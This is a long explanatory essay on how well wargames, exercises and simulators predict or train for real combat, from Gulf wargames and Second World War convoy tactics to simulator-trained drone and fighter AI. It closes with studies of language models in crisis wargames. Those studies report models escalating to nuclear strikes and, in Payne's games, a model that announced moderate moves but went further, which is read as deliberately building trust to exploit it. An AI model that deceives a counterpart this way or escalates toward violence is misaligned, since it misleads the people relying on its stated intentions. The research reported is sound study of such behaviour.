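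A leader can hear a sound warning and reasonably decide to take the risk. Trump had some evidence that Iran would leave the strait open. Iran had backed down in 2011 after a secret threat from Obama, and it had left the strait open in June 2025, when the United States bombed its nuclear sites. But this time the United States was trying to bring down the Iranian government, and Goldenberg's players had stopped holding back under that condition. Less than two weeks before the war, Iran had also partly closed the strait during an exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

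### Opening moves and staying power

The opening moves of a war are easier to forecast partly because they depend on things that already exist, such as roads, garrisons and missile ranges. Later moves also depend on the moves before them. If a forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each of ten successive decisions correctly, and her errors are independent, she has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right (0.8¹⁰).

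Will, endurance and outside support also affect one another. Lacey and his co-authors credited Zelensky with rallying Western support by staying in contact with the outside world, and Western weapons then helped Ukraine keep fighting. Gentile and colleagues were struck by how united NATO countries were in helping a non-member. Trump and his advisers, by contrast, seem to have expected allies to help reopen the strait, but the allies didn't.

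In the Gulf, much also depended on people who would not be represented in a game between two military staffs. Bolourchi points out that trade could not resume until shipowners, insurers and crews believed the passage was safe, however many Iranian targets the United States destroyed. A designer could add players for these groups, but would still have to guess how much danger they would accept.

The contrast has exceptions. The Marine Corps University players got the opening air campaign wrong, and Goldenberg's players correctly foresaw that Iran would escalate if its government's survival was at stake. The second forecast was about will, but it covered only one decision under a stated condition. It was harder to forecast how long each side could keep going. In June 2025 Admiral Brad Cooper, who would soon take charge of US forces in the Middle East, indicated to senators that the military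 could deal with a closure of the strait in a matter of "weeks and months". Nine months after the war began, most ships still could not pass through it normally.

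## Does practice in simulated combat make people better at real combat?

A wargame can teach its players something they use in a war even if it forecasts that war poorly. The strongest evidence comes from people who practised one kind of fight and then fought it, including officers of British convoy escorts in the Second World War, US Navy fighter pilots over Vietnam, and US Army tank crews in the 1991 Gulf War. The escort officers practised in a wargame, while the pilots and tank crews practised in exercises, using real aircraft and vehicles.

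### Hunting U-boats on a floor in Liverpool

In early 1942, German submarines were sinking so many merchant ships that Britain's supplies were in danger. The Royal Navy sent Captain Gilbert Roberts, who could no longer serve at sea because of tuberculosis, to Liverpool to set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit. Most of his staff were young members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens. Downes-Martin and colleagues reprint a history of the unit by Paul Strong.

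The team played on a floor divided into squares. Officers acting as escort commanders looked at it through a slit in a canvas screen, which limited their view much as darkness and distance would at sea. Each turn represented two minutes. The players wrote down their course and speed, and the staff moved model ships to match. The umpires drew the U-boat's track in brown chalk, which the players couldn't see through the slit.

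Roberts first used the game for research. Escorts usually responded to an attack by rushing to wherever they thought the U-boat was. His team replayed a recent battle from the German side and concluded that U-boats were slipping into the convoy on the surface, firing from between the columns of merchant ships, then diving and letting the convoy pass overhead. In the team's countermove, Raspberry, most of the escorts dropped behind the convoy and swept forward with sonar. Max Horton, then head of Britain's submarines, confirmed that he would attack a convoy the way the team thought U-boats did, and captured U-boat crews later supported many of the team's assumptions.

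About 5,000 officers took the unit's course. Roberts went over the results with them after each game, so they got feedback quickly. The feedback was also fairly accurate, because the umpires knew where the U-boat had been, whereas an escort commander at sea might never find out how close he had come. Roberts could also correct the game using intelligence reports and what graduates told him when they returned from the Atlantic.

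Some of the tactics worked almost at once. HMS Vidette, the first ship to try a method of creeping up on U-boats that shadowed convoys, sank one with its first pattern of depth charges. During a battle in September 1943, U-boats began sinking escorts with torpedoes that homed in on engine noise. Roberts's team gamed the problem during the battle and signalled an evasive turn to the escorts. Strong writes that the U-boats sank no more escorts in the remaining 36 hours, though he warns that sources on the battle disagree.

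Strong admires the unit, and nobody has counted how often its tactics failed. In March 1943, when the unit had been teaching for about a year, U-boats sank 22 ships from two convoys and lost only one of their own. In May, convoy SC-130 lost no ships and its defenders sank three U-boats. The course alone can't explain such a sudden change. By then the Allies also had more long-range aircraft over the middle of the ocean, better radar, and spare escort groups to send to convoys in trouble.

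A Canadian officer wrote that Roberts liked people to know he was "75% responsible" for defeating the U-boats, and that Roberts was probably right. But nobody can calculate a share like this, because the causes of the defeat reinforced each other. An aircraft that forces a U-boat to dive, for example, is more useful if the escorts know where to search for it.

### Topgun

Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft over North Vietnam shot down 118 MiG fighters and lost 55 of their own, a kill ratio of 2.1 to 1, much worse than in the Korean War. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) compares how the Navy and the Air Force responded. The Air Force mainly tried to improve its equipment. The Navy improved its missiles too, but also opened a fighter school in California, known as Topgun, whose first class graduated in April 1969.

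Topgun students flew practice fights against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. Each fight lasted only minutes, and instructors with combat experience could then explain what had gone wrong. Because the aircraft were real, pilots got accurate feedback on their manoeuvres. Feedback on shooting was less reliable, since they didn't fire missiles at each other. Graduates returned to their squadrons as training officers, so the school could influence many more pilots than it taught.

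When the air war resumed in 1972, Navy F-4 fighters shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft to them, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, a ratio of 2 to 1. If both services had been equally good, the Navy would have done this well less than 1% of the time. Navy pilots returning from a second tour described the MiGs as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

The Air Force is a useful comparison because its pilots flew versions of the same fighter against the same enemy and had no such school during the war. But the two services differed in other ways, including in the missiles they used. The Navy's newest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 shots, while the Air Force's newest version scored four in 31. At the Air Force's success rate, the Navy's 50 shots would have brought down about six MiGs (50 × 4/31). With the Navy's one other kill, its kill ratio would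 have been between 3 and 4 to 1.

This calculation probably overstates the missile's contribution, because a missile also hits more often when the pilot fires from a good position. Topgun instructors also told students to avoid another missile, the Sparrow, which often malfunctioned. The Navy used Sidewinders for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force used Sparrows for 30 of its 48.

Navy pilots also returned to the war for several cruises. The Air Force avoided sending anyone on a second tour until every pilot had done one, and by June 1968 its fighter pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft had fallen from more than 500 hours to 240. Better information also helped the Air Force, whose kill ratio rose to almost 4 to 1 after it opened a centre in 1972 to warn its pilots about approaching MiGs.

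Angevine concludes that training was the key difference, and Air Force crews said the same in interviews after the war. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right* calls the school an unqualified success but acknowledges "other contributing factors". Topgun very likely helped, but it can't explain the whole gap between kill ratios of 2 to 1 and 12 to 1.

The Air Force later built its own exercises, called Red Flag, around research indicating that pilots suffered most of their combat losses in their first ten missions. Officers hoped to give pilots those ten missions in peacetime. The plan was sensible, but the research doesn't prove that surviving pilots had learned from experience, because the enemy may have shot down the weaker pilots first.

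### The National Training Center and the Gulf War

In the 1980s, US Army units began fighting mock battles at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert. Lasers on the weapons and sensors on the vehicles showed immediately who had hit whom, and instructors reviewed each battle with the troops afterwards. The lasers could also give wrong results, because a bank of loose sand stops a laser. In the Gulf War, American tank rounds went through the sand around Iraqi tanks and then through the tanks themselves.

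*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that a resident opposing force, playing an enemy with Soviet-designed tanks, almost always beats visiting American units in simulated battles. In the Gulf War, units with the same American tanks destroyed Iraqi forces with very few losses. Biddle takes this contrast as evidence that the tanks alone didn't win the war. But the opposing force has fought hundreds of simulated battles on the same ground, so some of its skill may be knowledge of that desert terrain.

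Biddle's main example is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The fighting continued into the night, and the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. The Americans lost two vehicles, one of them to friendly fire. American gunners hit with 85% of their shots, better than the standard for peacetime tests.

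The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They hid their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground, and their forward posts gave no warning of the attack. Biddle used a combat simulation of the battle to see what would have happened without these mistakes, or with weaker American technology or skill.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost, of about 68 |
|---|---|
| As it was fought | 2 |
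| Iraqi tanks properly dug in, but no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned, but tanks behind loose sand | About 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in and crews warned | Almost 50 |
| No US thermal sights; Iraqis warned, but tanks behind loose sand | 39 |
| No US thermal sights or control of the air; both Iraqi mistakes | 40 |
| US force strung out after its long advance; both Iraqi mistakes | More than 25 |

The Americans lost at most three more vehicles when one Iraqi mistake was corrected, but nearly 50 when both were. Biddle argues that skill and technology therefore multiplied each other's effects. With thermal sights, the Americans could find a tank 2,000 metres away in a sandstorm, but only if the Iraqis had left it exposed. They then needed enough skill to arrive together and shoot accurately.

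This explains well why the victory was so one-sided, though most of these figures come from a computer model rather than battles. It is weaker evidence about training because, although Biddle shows that American skill mattered, soldiers can also become skilled through better recruitment, leadership and doctrine. The Army had reformed several of these after Vietnam, as The National Interest's *10 Lessons from the Battle of 73 Easting* points out.

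The best-known unit in the battle, Eagle Troop, had also done its mock battles at Hohenfels in Germany, not at the National Training Center. *Unit Training in the Gulf War* (Horowitz, Orlansky and colleagues, 1995) describes its preparation. Its commander, Captain H. R. McMaster, took over the troop a year before the battle and thought it below standard. He replaced a few soldiers, kept most of the others together, and used fuel and ammunition left over from other troops. The troop then trained in the Saudi desert for five weeks. McMaster recalled that he could not tell his crews what to do once the fighting started, and that they did the right thing without orders.

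Horowitz and colleagues wanted to learn which training had improved units' performance in the war. They searched Army, Navy and Air Force records and interviewed veterans, but found that nobody had kept the data needed to connect a unit's training with its performance in combat.

They did find that small units, which had practised extensively against opponents, performed remarkably well. Senior staffs had planned a great deal but rarely practised against an opposing side, and their weaknesses helped some Iraqi forces escape. We would expect this difference if practice helps, but it could also arise because coordinating a whole war is harder than fighting one tank battle.

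### Chess lessons and wargame lessons

The escort officers, pilots and tank crews had all practised tasks very close to the ones they later faced. Far transfer, where skill carries over to very different tasks, is much harder to find. Chess is a natural test because people have long hoped it teaches children to think ahead in general. In 2016 the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons and found that pupils improved by about a third of a standard deviation in mathematics, reading and general thinking skills.

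The gain would be worthwhile if chess caused it, but few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the pupils may have improved because of the extra attention or the excitement of doing something different. When researchers randomly assigned 100 English primary schools to have chess lessons or not, the pupils who had the lessons did no better in mathematics a year after they ended. Practice does make people better at chess itself.

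There is even less research on wargames. Wong and Heath (2021), both experienced wargamers, write in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?* that there is "little to no empirical research" showing that wargames promote learning, creative thinking or problem-solving. They say wargamers often retell the story of the interwar Newport games, but the department lacks basic research on why some countries learned from their games and others didn't. They also worry that games teach false lessons, such as that supplies will arrive or that allies don't matter.

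At the US Naval War College, students whose classes played a wargame of the 1944 battle of Leyte Gulf learned more about the course material than students whose classes did not. Instructors chose whether their classes would play, so the better results may partly reflect better or keener teachers. Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026) reviewed research on educational wargames and found that many studies report better decision-making and understanding, but that researchers measure learning inconsistently and rarely follow students over time. Neither the Naval War College results nor the review shows whether the students would later command better.

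### When to trust experience

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about experts. Kahneman had studied their errors, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The situation must contain signs that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. A person's confidence is not a good guide, because people also feel sure of themselves in situations with little to learn.

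Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, called a learning environment "kind" if people learn the right lessons from its feedback and "wicked" if the feedback misleads them. One of his examples is a doctor who became famous for predicting which patients would get typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. As his predictions kept coming true, he became more confident and more dangerous to his patients.

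In later work, Hogarth and his colleagues stressed that the setting where people learn must match the one where they use what they learned. Before the Vietnam War, missile testers got prompt, clear feedback, but on a task unlike combat, because they fired mostly at high-flying drones that didn't manoeuvre. They predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71% of the time, but fewer than 9% of its shots in the 1965–68 campaign brought down an aircraft.

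Real war can mislead people in the same way. After weeks of bombing in 1991, many Iraqi tank crews had learned to run for a shelter when they heard explosions, because aircraft usually aimed at the tanks. At 73 Easting, some of them seem to have mistaken the American ground attack for another air raid and left their tanks when they needed them.

### A gun duel, a campaign and a decision to go to war

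A gun duel between two aircraft meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Speed, height and the angle between the aircraft are regular cues, and physics limits what the opponent can do. A pilot learns within minutes whether a turn worked and can try again the same day. AI pilots have also practised this kind of fight in simulators.

If one manoeuvre wins 60% of duels and another wins 40%, a pilot would need to try each about 95 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At five duels a day, those 190 duels would take 38 days. A general can't compare two campaign plans this way, because no general will fight 190 campaigns.

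A campaign has some regular cues. Colonel Reyes can learn how fast a column uses fuel, or how long engineers need to build a bridge, and these lessons should hold in most wars. She will find it much harder to learn whether her overall plan was good, because the result arrives months later and also depends on weather, allies and the enemy's mistakes. A wargame can give her a result by the afternoon, but if the model or the umpire is wrong, she will only learn the wrong lesson faster. Roberts could at least check his game against the next convoy battle.

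Decisions to go to war meet these conditions least well. Few leaders make more than one or two such decisions, the cues differ each time, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. People may also change their minds later about who was right, as they did about Ludwig Beck's warning to Hitler. Like Hogarth's doctor, a leader may even cause what they predicted. If a president expects an attack and masses troops on the border, the neighbour may attack out of fear, and the president will conclude that the prediction was right.

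Murphy separates training, which assumes that somebody knows the correct response, from education, which prepares people for situations that have no agreed answer. His example of education is a Marine Corps War College class that played a board game about the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta. The students discovered that neither side had the resources to do everything it wanted. Murphy likes the ancient setting because students are less likely to treat the game as a manual for their next war. But they still have to apply its lessons to a very different war, and the research on chess gives little reason to expect them to do this on their own.

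Kahneman and Klein also warn that a professional can be expert in some parts of a job and not in others, without knowing which parts are which. After a year of wargames and exercises, Reyes may be right to trust her sense that an armoured column is about to run out of fuel. She may feel just as sure that the enemy government will negotiate when the column stops, though she has never had a chance to learn to predict that.

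## What happens when AI trained in a simulator acts in the physical world?

An AI agent can fly thousands of practice duels a day in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, while a human pilot can fly only a few. But the agent learns whatever earns reward in the simulator, including habits that work only because the simulator is inaccurate. For example, if the simulated motors respond faster than the real ones, an agent may learn to pull out of its dives at the last moment and hit the ground on its first real flight. The difference between how a trained system performs in its simulator and how it performs in the world is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

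*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) traces the gap between simulation and reality in drone racing to two main causes. A real drone doesn't move exactly as the simulator calculates. It also has to work out its position from blurred camera images and noisy sensors, whereas a simulator can supply the exact position.

### Narrowing the gap

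Developers can vary the simulator's settings during training, a technique called domain randomisation. The motors might be 30% weaker than normal in one practice flight, and the air resistance 40% higher in the next. The agent has to learn to fly under all these conditions. If the real machine falls within the range, the agent should be able to fly it too. The agent may fly more slowly as a result, because it has to allow for weak motors, which the real machine may not have.

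Developers can also fit the simulator to real data. They fly the drone, compare its movements with the simulator's predictions, correct the simulator and train the agent again. The corrections depend on the drone, its sensors and the place where it flew, so they may not work for another drone or track.

A third method is to keep training the agent in the real world. This avoids the simulator's errors, but real flights take time and crashes destroy machines. Developers can instead collect data from a few real flights, use it to correct the simulator, and do the extra training there.

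### Drone racing from 2023 to 2026

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift, a drone that flies itself. They trained its controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for approaching the next gate, keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and penalising it for crashing. A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel, and training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

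The researchers then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position. They used these recordings to correct the simulator, then trained the controller further in it.

To see how much this helped, they compared Swift in simulation with three other controllers: one trained in a simple simulator, one trained with randomised settings, and one that followed a path calculated in advance. All four completed the course under ideal conditions. When the researchers added realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics, only Swift could complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the other controllers had no real data. Given the same data on sensor noise, the others did better, but only Swift completed the course reliably.

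Three human champions practised on the real track for a week and then raced Swift. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second. If Swift and the pilots had been evenly matched, Swift would still have had about a 21% chance of winning at least 15 races, so its speed is better evidence of its ability than its race record. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera took a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs.

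Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the other drone, and four from hitting a gate. Swift didn't account for its opponent, so it took the same risks with a safe lead as it did when it was behind. It also relied on the track looking as it had in training, and it hadn't learned to recover from a crash.

At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, developers had much less control over the conditions. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the track and banned external position tracking. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) built the winning system at Delft University of Technology and describe it in *MonoRace*. They relied on randomisation, varying most of the simulated drone's properties by 40% or more.

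MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and nobody else recorded a time under 19 seconds. None of its human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, but MonoRace didn't record one in the final either, so that race was closer than the earlier times suggest.

The simulator predicted MonoRace's times well but its crashes less well, because it didn't accurately model errors in the drone's vision. One version, which won the main event for AI teams, crashed on two of its seven flights. Both times, violent manoeuvres had overloaded the sensor that measures acceleration. MonoRace also couldn't detect other drones. In a race between four AI drones, it flew into another team's drone and came third.

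The following year, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, by five heats to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026) reports that the institute's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. But in the deciding heat it clipped a gate and couldn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that a nearby drone could disturb the sensors until the AI lost control. The team had trained its models with disturbances, but some problems appeared only in real races.

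In all these races, the gates did not move, the aim was to get through them first, and engineers understood the drones' physics well. The other drones were the least predictable part and caused many of the failures. But even a human opponent could only get in the way or disturb the air.

### Air combat from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In August 2020, eight teams entered AI agents in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The agents flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gun duels. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. The best of these opponents learned by fighting saved copies of itself. Whenever a new version won often enough, the laboratory added it to the collection and continued the training.

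The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator, mainly through very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat an F-16 instructor 5–0, partly through aggressive head-on shots, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

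These results probably overstate how well the agents would have done in real aircraft. The agents had exact information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. They also hadn't learned the safety rules that pilots follow in training, including those that prevent damage to the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). A pilot who has spent years obeying such rules may be slow to counter an opponent that ignores them. Heron's human opponent lasted longer in the fifth fight, after he changed tactics, so he might have done better in a longer series.

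In December 2022, engineers loaded AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. The agents flew the real aircraft with a safety pilot on board, but their opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not quantify.

In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks practising dogfighting against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and that September, and its safety pilots never had to take over. Officials told Defense News that the agents had performed well, but refused to say how often they had beaten the human pilot. The flights are good evidence that AI agents could fly a fighter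 safely in close combat, but the public can't tell whether their 5–0 superiority in simulation carried over to real flight.

These flights had much in common with the simulator. Two aircraft with well-known performance fought at close range, each trying to get into a position to shoot, and neither fired real weapons. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A still lacked, including real sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions beyond air combat.

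Later tests introduced some of these conditions. In autumn 2025, in a project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School used the X-62A to test agents that had learned to dodge missiles. Lockheed Martin had trained dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomised settings, moved the best ones to more realistic simulators, and chosen at least five for about six real flights. Participants told the magazine Aerospace America that the agents mostly flew as expected. But one agent turned left by banking right and pushing forward on the controls, instead of banking left and pulling back, which made the crew float out of their seats.

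The missiles in these flights existed only in a computer. The participants wanted to know whether the agents' behaviour would carry over to a real aircraft, and they agreed that it had. But a real missile may move differently from a simulated one, so these flights couldn't show whether the agents would dodge it.

The X-62A has since used a real sensor as well. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that AI agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. These are claims by the Air Force and a manufacturer about their own work. Reaching an aircraft is also easier than defeating one that fights back.

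All these flights were tests, not military exercises or combat. Wood, Robbins and colleagues point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that armed forces often classify the details of their newest systems or publish only some of them. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how simulator-trained agents have performed in exercises or war.

### How small errors add up

If a simulator's errors are small enough, we can calculate the most they could change an agent's total reward. Suppose an agent makes H decisions and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its starting situation, its policy, and the reward for each action in each situation are the same in the simulator and in the world.

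After each action, the simulator assigns a probability to every possible next situation. Suppose its probability for any event at the next step is within e of the true probability (a total variation distance of at most e). If e is 0.01 and an enemy column has a true 30% chance of arriving at the next step, the simulator's probability is between 29% and 31%.

Now imagine running the simulator and the world side by side, with their chance events matched as closely as possible.

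1. At the first step, both are in the same situation, so the expected rewards are equal.
2. As long as the two runs are still together, the chance that they come apart at the next move is at most e.
3. By step t there have been t − 1 moves, so the chance that they have come apart is at most (t − 1)e.
4. The rewards are the same while the runs are together, and can differ by at most 1 once they are apart. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most (t − 1)e.
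5. Adding this up over all H steps gives e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)), which equals eH(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.01 and 10 steps, the total reward can differ by at most 0.01 × 10 × 9/2 = 0.45, out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, it can differ by at most 0.01 × 100 × 99/2 = 49.5, out of a possible 100. Making the task ten times as long makes the maximum difference 110 times as large. An error of 1% per step is therefore minor in a short fight but could be very serious in a long campaign.

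This limit describes only the worst case. At 201 steps with e = 0.01, it equals the whole possible reward, so it no longer rules out any outcome. MonoRace's controller sent 500 commands a second, or about 8,000 in a 16-second race, and the drone still finished. In the worst case, one small difference ruins every later step, but a drone that drifts a few centimetres off course can see the next gate and correct itself. A commander who loses a brigade because of a small error cannot undo the loss that way, so the worst case matters more in a campaign than in a drone race.

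### When the enemy does something the simulator lacks

The limit is useful only if somebody knows e. Engineers can estimate it for a drone by flying the drone repeatedly, because the physics stay the same from one flight to the next. In a war, what happens next also depends on the enemy, who can change their behaviour to defeat the other side.

Suppose an agent learns to defend Colonel Reyes's river in a simulator where the enemy can attack the northern crossing, attack the southern one or wait. Her staff compare the simulator with records of past exercises and estimate that e is 0.01. The real enemy then gets into her radio network and orders her reserve to leave. This event had a probability of zero in the simulator, so if its true probability was 60%, the simulator was off by at least 0.6 at that step, not 0.01.

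If the enemy was certain to do it, e is 1. For a ten-step battle, the formula then gives a limit of 1 × 10 × 9/2 = 45. The total reward can't exceed 10 anyway, so the limit is correct but gives Reyes no useful guarantee.

More records wouldn't necessarily help, since the enemy may choose the false order precisely because it works against the agent's plan. Domain randomisation wouldn't help either if it only changed the values of settings already in the simulator. An agent could practise against attackers who are 50% faster or 50% stronger and still never meet one who uses the radio. This is another case of structural indeterminacy, because nobody knows the full list of possible actions.

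A designer who thinks of false orders can add them to the simulator, and the agent can then learn to check suspicious messages. Each addition makes the agent harder to surprise, but the designer can't calculate how many possibilities are still missing.

### Military plans that pass in a simulator

Researchers have also tried using AI agents for larger military decisions in simulation. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation by a US Marine officer, describes learning agents organised like a chain of command, with higher-level agents giving tasks to lower ones. The full design did not improve performance in its first tests, even though the agents were both trained and tested in simulation.

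A newer approach uses language models to write the plan and a simulator to check it. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models partly because reinforcement-learning agents often do badly when new weapons or deployments appear. But a language model can write a convincing plan that is physically impossible, such as one that sends a vehicle where it can't go or fires ammunition that isn't available.

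Their system therefore divides the work among three agents, one to look for routes, one to assess the situation, and one to coordinate the units' actions. It also checks the plan for broken rules, such as exceeding an ammunition limit. It then runs the plan several times in a combat simulator called ACTS, where an AI opponent predicts the movements of the most important units and directs its defences against them. The simulator reports how often the mission succeeded and the losses involved.

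Compared with a language model that wrote its plan in a single step, the system improved mission success by 19.4% and cut costs by 41.7%. The AI opponent also suppressed the attacking forces 31.8% more than an opponent that followed fixed rules did. This makes the AI opponent a harder test, which is useful for finding weak plans, but it doesn't show that the opponent behaves more like a real enemy.

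Huang and colleagues validated the system in simulation, so these figures measure how well its plans perform in ACTS. If ACTS overestimates how often a missile hits, a plan that relies on that missile may succeed in every run. A more skilled opponent won't necessarily expose the error, because it fights under the same simulated rules.

The X-62A's engineers had a way to find such errors. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, they recreated the aircraft's real behaviour in the simulator, and could develop and test a change to the agent within hours. An army could test parts of a plan similarly, for example by driving a column along the chosen road and measuring how much fuel it uses. But it can't test the enemy's response in the same way, because the real enemy won't take part until the war starts.

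## What do language models do in crisis wargames, and why do results differ?

A language model usually plays a wargame without having practised it, unlike an agent trained in a simulator. In a crisis wargame, the model leads a government and decides whether to threaten a rival, use a nuclear weapon or give way. Models used nuclear weapons almost every time in one set of games, but kept finding ways to avoid a war in another.

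### The first experiments

In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that Cicero's planning came mainly from reinforcement learning. They wanted to see what ordinary language models would do if the models had to plan for themselves.

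In each of the study's games, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. It chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Offsetting one nuclear attack would take 30 de-escalating actions, so a few violent moves could dominate the average score.

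All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of actions by GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without feedback training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly.

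*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that another team found similar results in 12 newer models. But Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that users can easily change this behaviour. They reran part of the experiment with a small model, and the countries it played had an average escalation score of 6.37. When they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, the average fell by 57%, to 2.76. Making its word choices less random cut the score by 48%.

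Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a short instruction can make a model less aggressive, though presumably another instruction could make it more aggressive. They did not measure whether the less aggressive countries achieved their aims.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and three OpenAI models played the same wargame, a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated teams of players. The study compared how often people and models chose each of 21 possible actions. It found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. These counts may overstate the agreement, because a test can miss a real difference when there are too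 few games.

The simulated teams resembled people much less in how they reached decisions. In their discussions, they kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did.

In most of these experiments, the models chose from a list of options. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) instead let five models write their own advice to the president in a similar crisis. They asked each model the same question 20 times and compared all 190 pairs of answers. Every model gave answers that differed in meaning as well as wording. For most of the models, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the model's built-in randomness. Researchers who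 use only one wording may therefore mistake an effect of that wording for a tendency of the model.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises between two fictional nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Newer models have since replaced all three.

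On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, each with a value that they couldn't see:

| Kind of option | Number of options | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
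| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals and threats, up to one tactical strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| All-out nuclear attack | 1 | 1,000 |

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side escalated to threatening cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, including threats, that Payne could follow up.

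The 95% figure is easy to misread because it counts games, not moves. An average game had about 31 moves (2 × 329 / 21). If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). The most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or something more severe in at most 11% of its moves, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising coverage of Payne's experiment. A rate of 11% would still be extremely high for a real government.

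The models also differed in how they used their announcements. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its mid-level actions, some of which were nuclear, went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's written reasoning sometimes described such a plan, but a model's explanation is not always a reliable account of how it reached a decision.

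### The reversal under deadlines

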